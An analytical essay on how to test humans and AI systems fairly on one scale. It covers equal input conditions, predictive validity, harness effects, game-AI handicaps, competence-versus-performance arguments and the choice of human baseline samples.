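# Fair intelligence tests for humans and machines: equal conditions and the prediction of real-world performance

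## What a fair test is and how a test is checked

An intelligence test is a set of tasks given under controlled conditions and scored by fixed rules, so that people's results can be compared. The French psychologist Alfred Binet developed the first modern one in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's performance with that of others the same age (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). Test publishers still compare people with one another, and they scale the scores so that the average person gets an IQ of 100. An IQ therefore shows how a person did relative to a group of people.

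Researchers and journalists now give such tests to AI systems as well. Researchers also give a sample of people a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) and treat their scores as the human baseline. Both practices rank people and machines on one scale. Whether the ranking means anything depends on how fair the test is, and people who call a test fair usually mean two things.

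### The two conditions

In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo looks for a definition that covers both people and AI agents, and gives two conditions for a fair test. The first is that every test taker receives the same input conditions in the same testing situation. Input conditions are everything the test taker gets: the instructions, the examples, the form of the material (such as a picture or a string of numbers), the time, the tools and the number of attempts. The second is that the test reflects the real world for all test takers, meaning that those who do well on it also tend to do well outside it.

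Chen formalizes the second condition as the reflection principle ("reflectness" in the original). When test taker S beats test taker S\* in the testing environment, a theory T of intelligence reflects well if S is also likely, other things being equal, to beat S\* in similar real-world environments.

In the principle, "likely" means only that the odds are better than even, a much weaker requirement than the "close correlation" between test results and real performance that Chen asks for in the same passage. "Similar" leaves open how much a task can differ from the test and still be covered. A test of mental arithmetic should presumably predict performance in bookkeeping to some degree and in selling carpets not at all, but anyone whose test fails to predict performance in some job can reply that the job was not similar enough. S and S\* may also be of different kinds. If S is an AI system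 and S\* is a person, evidence that the test ranks people correctly does not settle whether it ranks this pair correctly.

Both conditions come from older sources. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Code of Fair Testing Practices in Education* (2025), an older text posted online that year, defends standard tests and standard administration because they help give all test takers a comparable opportunity to show what they know. Sameness is a means to comparable opportunity here, so the two can conflict.

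Prediction is an equally familiar requirement. Legg and Hutter want a good test of human intelligence to be repeatable, valid, as free as possible of tester and cultural bias, and able to predict, for instance, later academic performance. They include predictive power because it shows that the test measures more than the ability to answer its own questions. Their companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), gives a longer list for machines. Among other things, a machine test should be valid, unbiased towards any culture or species, independent of human judges' opinions, able to measure intelligence from very low to superhuman levels, and quick to run automatically. Neither list explicitly includes identical inputs, and the list for machines has no separate entry for predictive power.

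Professional testers now take more responsibility for fairness than they used to. Anne Davidson's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (Center for Assessment, 2025) compares the last two editions of the main American guide, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 1999 edition found little or no consensus on what fairness was and left most of the question to the people who use tests. The 2014 edition treats fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. It defines a fair test as one that measures the same thing in all test takers, produces scores that mean the same for all of them, and does not help or hinder anyone because of personal characteristics irrelevant to the test's purpose. This standard concerns what scores mean, so a tester can meet it without treating everyone identically.

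### Reliability and validity

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a test as reliable if its measures are replicable and consistent. Legg and Hutter similarly say that a person who retakes a test shortly afterwards should not do much better. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, even if the person standing on it weighs 65. The Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a human, has poor reliability because the verdict depends on the judge. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed it, and one of the judges explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

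Reliability is not enough, as the scale that reads five kilograms too heavy shows. Testers also want construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A construct is an unseen quality, such as reasoning ability. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl formalised the term "construct validity", and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI. The Center for Assessment article gives a simple example of a test that lacks it, a mathematics test that relies so heavily on language that it becomes a test of reading.

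Some instruments are easy to check. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, give the example of the column of mercury that registers blood pressure. Physiologists know how differences in pressure produce differences in the column's height. Richardson and Norgate argue that nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive ability, so the makers of IQ tests have had to rely on indirect evidence.

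Some of that evidence comes from comparing tests with one another. Two tests of arithmetic should rank people in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. A test of arithmetic should agree less closely with a test of courtesy, which they call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. A little under half had no published argument or evidence that they measured what their makers said they did.

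A test also needs content validity, which means that its tasks cover the whole construct and not only the part that is easy to measure. A driving test held entirely in a car park would be reliable and would measure some real driving skill, but it would miss other skills, such as driving in traffic.

Other evidence comes from outside testing. The tester picks a criterion, an outcome that the scores should predict, and measures how closely the scores correlate with it. The strength of this correlation is called predictive validity. For a university entrance exam, the criterion might be marks at the end of the first year. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies these definitions to AI, where predictive validity means whether a score predicts how a system performs once people are using it.

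The criterion, the measure of performance that a test is meant to predict, also needs checking. In research on hiring tests it is nearly always a supervisor's rating, and a supervisor can be wrong. The criterion also should not be another form of the same test. Richardson and Norgate give little weight to the correlation between IQ scores and school marks because test makers wrote many of the items with schoolwork in mind.

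### Correlation and its square

Psychologists usually state predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the outcomes rise with the scores in a perfectly straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 the outcomes fall as the scores rise. If x is a test score, y an outcome, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

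Suppose five applicants score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a hiring test. The firm hires all five and a year later marks their work 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, in the same order. Both averages are 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the average score by their distance from the average mark gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for the scores and 10 for the marks. The correlation, r, is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, which is 0.8.

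The square of r, here 0.64, is the share of variance explained. The squared differences between the five marks and their average add up to 10. The best straight-line forecast from the test scores would still leave squared errors adding up to 3.6, so the test accounts for the other 6.4, or 64 per cent. Squaring makes most correlations look much smaller. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 25 per cent, 0.3 becomes 9 per cent and 0.2 becomes 4 per cent. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

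Chen's reflection principle is about pairs of test takers, and a correlation can be converted into the proportion of pairs that a test puts in the right order. The five workers form ten pairs, and in eight of them the higher scorer also did the better work. In a large group where scores and outcomes jointly follow the bell curve, the expected proportion is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 then puts two in three pairs in the right order, and a correlation of 0.2 about 56 in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Any correlation above zero technically satisfies the principle in such a group, so people using a test still have to decide how high the correlation must be before they trust a ranking.

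A test's reliability limits how well its scores can predict any outcome, because some of the differences between scores are noise. If two sittings of the same test correlate at 0.64, then under the standard theory of measurement error, the scores cannot be expected to correlate with any outcome at more than 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

### How the two conditions come apart

A test can meet either condition and fail the other. Chen repeats a case from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests that anybody could have given to everybody in the same way. They expected to find laws connecting the scores with other quantities but found none, so the scores were useless for prediction and the psychologists discarded the measure.

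Legg and Hutter imagine a computer that contains only a separate routine for each common type of IQ question, such as shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable score on the same questions given to people, yet it would be "next to useless" at anything else. In people, IQ questions do predict academic performance. Since the questions are the same in both cases, predictive validity depends on the population as well as the test, and a figure obtained from one population does not automatically apply to another.

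A test can also break the first condition and still meet the second. For example, most applicants to an engineering school might take a mathematics exam in print, while a blind applicant takes it in braille with twice the time. The exam breaks the first condition because the inputs differ in form and duration, but it meets the second if braille scores predict first-year marks as well as print scores do. Whether a change of this kind does harm depends on what the test is for. A mathematics exam still tests mathematics when the problems are read aloud, but reading the passage aloud in a reading test changes the skill being tested.

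Early IQ testing provides a real case similar to the imaginary braille exam. Lewis Terman of Stanford University produced an English version of Binet's test and revised it because the French age norms did not suit American children, so children in the two countries worked on different material. Legg and Hutter nonetheless report that Binet's results predicted French children's schoolwork well, and that standard intelligence tests in general predict academic performance.

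The two conditions are easy to confuse, and Chen confuses them in a citation. Just after stating them, Chen says that the use of IQ tests to assess job performance has raised concerns about fairness, and cites Richardson and Norgate. But Richardson and Norgate question the evidence that IQ predicts job performance at all. They re-examine the data and the statistical corrections behind the usual correlation of about 0.5, and advise considerable caution in citing it. The bias they discuss is that of supervisors, whose ratings serve as the measure of job performance. One could defend the citation by saying that a test that predicts nothing is unfair on Chen's definition, so a doubt about prediction is a doubt about fairness. Still, the complaint that a test favours other people is different from the complaint that it predicts nobody's job performance, and different evidence would settle each.

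There are four views on how to weigh the two conditions and whether any test can meet them for people and machines together. The strictest is that people and machines must get the same material, time and tools, because any difference in treatment might explain a difference in score. Others hold that identical conditions can favour one kind of test taker, so the tester should adjust them until each kind has a comparable chance to show what it can do. Sceptics reply that a test built for people measures something else in a machine, so it lacks measurement invariance, the property that equally able members of two groups can expect the same score on every item. Others would judge a test by its predictions, whatever its inputs, and ask for equal prediction, meaning that the same score should predict the same outcome for a person as for a machine.

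## The case for giving people and machines the same conditions

A test score depends on the test taker and on the conditions of the test. When a person and an AI system work under identical input conditions and one scores higher, the tester can attribute the difference to the test takers. If the AI system had more time, clearer instructions or a calculator, its higher score has at least two possible explanations, and the tester cannot distinguish between them from the scores alone. This is the logic of a controlled experiment, and it is the best argument for refusing any departure from identical conditions, even a well-meant one.

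Results in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it is hard to correct scores afterwards for differences in test conditions. In the study, AI models built software agents for business tasks such as checking invoices and rebooking flights. Two of the models worked in more than one harness, which is the software around a model that presents the task to it, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 11.9 per cent in the researchers' harness and 33.3 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's Opus 5 rose only from 55.7 to 59.1 per cent in Anthropic's harness, so a correction based on Opus 5 would have been far too small for GPT-5.5. The cause of the gains is also unclear. The companies' harnesses did not apply the researchers' limits on time and turns, and each company tunes its model to its own tools, so the looser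 limits and the better fit could both have helped.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed plan for testing people and machines under equal conditions. Shane Legg, whose 2007 work with Hutter came up earlier, is a co-author. The paper treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have.

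Burnell and colleagues' first step is to test the system on tasks for ten faculties. Eight of these are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several faculties at once. Some tasks should isolate a single faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The testers should keep the tasks private, because a system trained on the answers could score well without having the ability. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want several formats for each faculty, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower anybody's score.

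Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format, external tools and worked examples, if any. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real-world work calls on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults, often through schooling.

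The last step calculates, for each faculty, the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best human score instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They want uncertainty reported throughout, partly because the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.

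The protocol is a plan, and its example profiles describe imaginary systems. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing. The protocol also meets only the first of the two requirements for a fair test, that people and machines take it under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to think that each faculty matters outside the test (a system that cannot plan should do badly at long tasks), but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

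Even "the same instructions" needs some interpretation, because people read with their eyes, while a language model receives text already divided into short strings of characters. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a general intelligence should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it written down. They hold the wording constant, though the physical input differs. It is harder to say whether that is close enough when the material is visual, as in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

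### The whole system or the bare model

An AI product today is a model plus instructions, tools and sometimes other models that it can call. Burnell and colleagues choose to test the whole product. Companies often do not disclose how the parts work, and the parts may not be cleanly separable. Users would also learn little about the product they use from a score for the bare model.

They raise an objection to their own choice. If the harness counts, a model becomes more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a task measures. Looking up historical events on the internet tests a system's ability to search rather than its memory for history. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools that the testers expect the AI systems to use.

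A thought experiment from Chen supports the opposite view. An ordinary person placed inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision will solve many problems better than before. Chen thinks most of us would still consider the person equally intelligent, since the same person is controlling the robot. On this view, the harness is like the robot, and a fair comparison would exclude it.

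I do not think either side is simply wrong, because they are answering different questions.

A buyer choosing between a person and a product wants to know how the product performs with everything that comes with it, and how the person performs with their usual tools. Accountants use calculators at work, so a human baseline measured without them doesn't reflect real bookkeeping. A researcher who wants to credit an ability to the model, however, has to hold the harness fixed, as Srivastava and colleagues did when they ran seven models in one harness.

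### Microworlds

Chen proposes to meet both conditions with microworlds, simulated environments in which the tester controls the inputs and records every decision. Psychologists already use them to study how people solve complex problems, such as reaching a revenue target in a shop.

Chen's example is a robot that helps with laundry. The tester sets the amount and type of washing, the weather and the accuracy of the forecast, and gives people and robots the same simulated day. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The tester measures prediction by asking when would be a good time to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and measures benefit by checking how wet the clothes are at the end. Simulation also lets the tester give everyone the same motor skills, which solves the problem of the robot suit, and skip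 ahead to the outcome. Simulation cannot give everyone the same prior knowledge, although Chen suggests in one passage that it can.

Chen adds that a simulation based on a real scenario perfectly meets the second condition, that the test should reflect the real world. This resemblance is a reason to expect scores to predict performance, but testing that would require sending the same people and robots into real homes and checking whether the ranking held. A simulation leaves out whatever its designer did not think of, such as a child who needs a particular shirt by eight o'clock. If people handle such things much better than robots do, the ranking could reverse, even if the simulated weather is realistic.

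*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers some evidence of how much a missing detail can matter. It compared AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. The tasks normally include a scoring function that shows how well the work is going, which real research seldom offers, so Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to withhold it. On a scale where the human expert baseline is 1, Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The two models stayed in the same order, but Opus 5 went from slightly above the human baseline to about half of it. The experts never tried the rewritten tasks and might have slowed down too, so how Opus 5 would compare with them without the scoring function is unknown, and 0.54 is only a lower bound.

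### What "the same" has to cover

Designers of game-playing AI ran into this problem years ago. Physical skill matters little in chess and Go. A person placed the stones for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and using a robotic arm instead would not have made the match fairer. But quick hands and eyes are part of playing video games well, so designers tried to slow their systems down.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews two well-known attempts to equalize conditions. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands many units at once. It beat two professionals in private matches while it could observe the whole map, except for areas the game hides from players. DeepMind then required it to move the camera much as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals, though a single match cannot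 show that the camera restriction caused the loss. DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's rate of actions, but critics still complained that it was too efficient at controlling many units together.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. OpenAI gave it a reaction delay of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. But the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed to moments when the agents interrupted a spell or combined their powers in ways that seemed impossible for people. The agents also had an advantage that the delay did not remove, because they received the health and attack value of every unit in sight as data, while a person has to click on the units one by one. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019.

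Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between people and machines can be unfair: input, output (including speed and precision), experience of the game, knowledge compiled by others, computing power, psychology and common sense. They conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete completely fairly with people.

That conclusion follows only if every difference between the players counts as a condition. Canaan and colleagues themselves observe that contests between people usually regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat knowledge, calculation and steady nerves as skill. If a test equalised those too, it would have nothing left to measure. Defenders of identical conditions can therefore settle for equalising what the tester provides.

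Speed remains hard to handle because it is a trait of the player but can still mask the ability being tested. Limiting reaction time makes StarCraft a better test of strategy, but it may also make the game a worse guide to practical use, since some real jobs reward very fast action. Burnell and colleagues would measure response speed alongside the other results, which avoids choosing a limit. Chen would match the time limit to the ability being tested, with loose limits for planning and a single quick attempt for reactions.

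Chen points out that the same reward does not motivate everyone equally. Someone playing a puzzle game may give up a few points to enjoy it more, while the designers of an AI system probably built it to pursue only the score. A tester can pay people well enough to make them try, but cannot show that the people and the system tried equally hard.

### Matched and unmatched conditions in 2026

Two studies from October 2026 show how much current practice varies. Jaffe and Sherburn worked hard to match the conditions for people and machines. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with past contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, and listed the conditions that differed.

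| | Jaffe and Sherburn: experts | Jaffe and Sherburn: AI models | Alarifi and Alam: contestants | Alarifi and Alam: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 120 hours, with 40 hours of computing | The same | Five hours for three tasks | One response per run |
| Feedback | Scores on practice data | The same | Results after each submission | None |
| Result used | Best attempt by any expert on the task | Average over six runs | Best result on each part of the task, from up to 50 submissions | The single submission |

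Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks. The experts and models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same for all of them, wrote and ran the code. The researchers did not tell this system whether it was working for a person or a model. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A score of 2 means reaching the same result with half the computing time.

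Some conditions still differed. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand, and the comparison used their best attempt but the model's average. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, against $282 for Opus 5.5, so the same money would have paid for about 32 runs of the model. These differences all favoured the experts, so they cannot explain why the model did better. The ban on AI help in designing experiments worked against the experts, which limits what the result shows about how the model compares with researchers as they now work.

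The same reasoning applies to the olympiad, where GPT-5.5 beat the average contestant on one task and fell short on the other two. Contestants could submit up to 50 times and learn from each result, while the model had no second chances. That difference cannot explain the model's win. Its two losses could reflect either weaker ability or this disadvantage, and we cannot tell which from the study.

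Alarifi and Alam also found that the phrasing of instructions can change scores considerably. They phrased each task in nine ways, and GPT-5.5's average score on one task ranged from 57.7 to 79.4 out of 100. A tester who gives everyone the same wording may therefore still choose one that suits the model badly.

### Which people?

Matching the conditions helps little if the human sample is poor. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review documented problems including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and results without any measure of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for the further problem that developers report scores "above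 human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

McCaslin and colleagues drew up a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they recruited them and elicited their performance, and how the human test differed from the AI test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard and found that the developers had included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few entirely.

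Better reporting does not resolve the objection that "human level" depends on which humans the tester sampled. Suppose a system scores 55 on a test. Adults with a secondary education average 60, all adults average 50, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The system outperforms about 37 per cent of adults with a secondary education and 63 per cent of all adults, so whether it is above the human median depends on the sample.

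Romero and colleagues propose to use the whole world population as the reference. They take test items with known human success rates, have a language model rate what each item demands, and then ask language models to estimate how many people worldwide would get it right. If p is that proportion, the item's difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. The base turned out to vary between abilities. One step up in the rated demand on attention went with a roughly 17-fold fall in the estimated success rate, compared with about fivefold for knowledge, so the same rated level can be much rarer in one ability than in another.

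The estimate of p is the weak point because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues checked the method by asking language models to estimate a full sample's results from those of one subgroup. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, against about 7 when they used the subgroup's figures unchanged. On TIMSS, a more varied international school test of mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The estimates there also tracked the true pattern of difficulty less well than the unchanged subgroup figures did, with correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 against about 0.83. The method is promising for simple reasoning items, but it cannot yet supply a world baseline for school subjects.

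A less ambitious answer to the objection is to name the comparison group. IQ scores are also relative to a group, and they are still meaningful. "Above the median for adults with a secondary education" is a definite claim that can be checked. The right group depends on the decision at hand. An employer should compare a system with people who do the job, while a government weighing effects on the whole population needs a much broader sample. It also helps to report results for more than one group. Alarifi and Alam gave averages for all contestants and for gold medallists, and GPT-5.5 scored below the medallists on all three tasks, including the one where it beat the average contestant.

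## The case for adjusting the conditions to each kind of test taker

Identical conditions support a comparison only if they are equally hard on everyone. All candidates may get an exam booklet with the same small print, but it lowers the marks only of those with weak eyesight. Researchers who want testers to adjust the conditions rely on a distinction between competence (what a test taker can do) and performance (what it does under particular test conditions). A score records performance, so to infer competence from it, the tester also has to consider what else could have raised or lowered the score.

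### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (how they use it). A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most readers have to go back over "The parcel that the clerk that the manager hired lost turned up" because they run out of working memory. They know every rule of grammar in the sentence, and with a pencil and some time they can work out who lost what. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge itself. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone who compares people with machines needs to tell these two kinds of failure apart.

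Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, takes the method from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without seeming to care that the toys will fall. They may know nothing about gravity, or they may only have poor control of their hands. A test that counts dropped toys gives babies and adults identical conditions, but in babies it mostly measures hand control. Psychologists therefore showed babies puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if surprised.

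Adjusted conditions can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, perhaps because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

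### Firestone's three factors

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison "species-fair", each with an experiment on image recognition.

One way to adjust the conditions is to give machines human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition network misclassifies it. The network reads the exact values in the image file, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several standard networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. These alterations fooled people too, at least when they saw the images only briefly. A cat altered so that the networks classified it as a dog had features that looked doglike to people. At least part of the original difference therefore came from eyesight, although many had taken it as proof that networks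 and people process images very differently.

Researchers can also do the reverse and give people the limits of machines. Networks classify certain meaningless patterns, with high confidence, as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe that pattern as grey bars over a swirl, but the network can only output a label from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone showed people these patterns and made them choose between the network's label and one or more labels drawn at random from the same list. People picked the network's label more often than chance. This shows only that the labels are not arbitrary, because people could pick a label without believing that it was correct.

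Firestone's third factor is giving each kind of test taker its own version of the task. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs into smaller and smaller patches. People could recognise an aeroplane from a patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply once the patch shrank slightly further. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks do not. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the network, its accuracy fell just as sharply. People and networks still needed different patches, so they rely on different parts of a picture, but this difference is smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues claimed.

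A defender of identical conditions could accept the first two factors, since both make the conditions more alike, but the third departs from that standard. Firestone compares it to research on how animals learn from rewards, where psychologists give water to rats and money to human adults. Giving the rats money too would make the conditions identical, but it would teach the researchers nothing about rats.

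### Auxiliary factors in language models

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. It describes three kinds of "auxiliary factor", meaning anything outside the competence under test that can make a capable system fail.

An auxiliary task demand is an extra task that a test's designers add unintentionally. For example, a tester can check a language model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the tester can instead compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. To answer the question, a model must judge grammar as well as grasp it, and a small model may only be able to grasp it. *Agentic Large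 Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case from false-belief tests, in which the test taker must say where a character will look for something that was moved while the character was away. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing the model can do before it answers, like making a student do a sum without pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this with an experimental model that lets users set the number of internal processing steps. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Given the same question each time, the same model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

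The last kind is mechanistic interference, in which one process inside the model disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The networks developed a general method for adding, but answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until later training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the general method exists, even if it is fragile, because researchers can isolate it from the process that interferes with it.

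Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways testers overlook such factors. Testers may give the model less support than they give people, or they may include a step that is trivial for people and hard for a model. A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to prove the second mistake. In one such puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the matching change turns "pqrs" into "pqrt". Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on these and other kinds of puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet and showed the new order to the test takers. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably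 without tools.

If counting is the obstacle, a model that receives the position of every letter along with the puzzle should recover most of its lost accuracy. If the obstacle is instead an inability to reason by analogy, the positions should help very little.

### Lampinen's study of nested sentences

Unequal support is easier to demonstrate. The best-known case concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one clause sits inside another and each verb has to agree with its own noun. The inner verb, "holds", agrees with "man", though "cabinet" is closer and the verb for "keys" has not yet appeared. Many linguists regard the ability to process such structures as a hallmark of human language.

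Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 61 Italian psychology students on sentences of this type. The students knew that some sentences would contain an error and had to press a key when they spotted one. They did 40 practice trials at the start of both sessions and were told after every trial whether they were right. On the inner verbs of the hardest sentences, they still did only slightly better than chance, while the neural network, which was of an older type, did worse than chance.

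A follow-up, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021), switched to English and to GPT-2, an early model of the type that most chatbots now use. It tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The models made few errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its noun. When three words, such as "near the cabinet", separated the two, all four models fell below chance in one condition, where the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. The models received only the beginning of each sentence, with no instructions, practice, examples or feedback.

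Andrew Lampinen's 2024 study gave models something closer to what the students had received. It tested two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every structure, and both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lappin adds that the two-example prompt contained less information than the students' instructions. The models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

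Lampinen also reanalysed the students' results. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reports that even after training, the students performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Without practice, people might have looked about as incapable as the models.

Lampinen changed the model as well as the conditions, from GPT-2 to Chinchilla. Size alone is unlikely to explain the better results, because the much larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance on these sentences without examples. The same models also improved when they were given eight examples instead of two. It is harder to tell whether the examples revealed an ability or taught one, but the same is true of the students' practice, so the comparison is at least more even than before.

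The comparison is still not fully even, and may now favour the model. The students saw one word every half-second and could not look back, whereas a language model has access to the whole sentence. Oh and Linzen, whom Lappin cites, think this explains why models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks. Firestone's approach would then require handicapping the model or giving people the sentence in print. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, mention a 2022 study that handicapped a model by degrading its record of the preceding words. The model's behaviour on complex nested sentences then came to resemble people's.

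Later work supports Lampinen on grammar but not on understanding. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to correct and incorrect versions of the same sentence. Millière reports that the models scored nearly perfectly on most constructions but not on nested clauses, where people were also near chance. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models who did what to whom in sentences with nested clauses. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and are now well out of date, answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly when there was one nested clause. With six, they answered only 24 to 52 per cent correctly without extended reasoning. With three or more, they did better on sentences that described plausible events, which suggests that they were partly guessing from general knowledge. Extended reasoning raised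 accuracy, as one would expect if limited processing was part of the problem. The human comparison was a pilot with three volunteers per sentence, too small to show whether people do better.

### Buckner's charge against the human baseline

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that testers also get the human side of the comparison wrong. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* uses "anthropofabulation", a word from Buckner's 2013 article, for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. People imagine that their own thinking is rational, transparent to themselves and independent of outside help, and so they overlook the help that human test takers receive. In some studies that compared children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap, while strangers tested the chimpanzees from behind a plexiglass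 screen.

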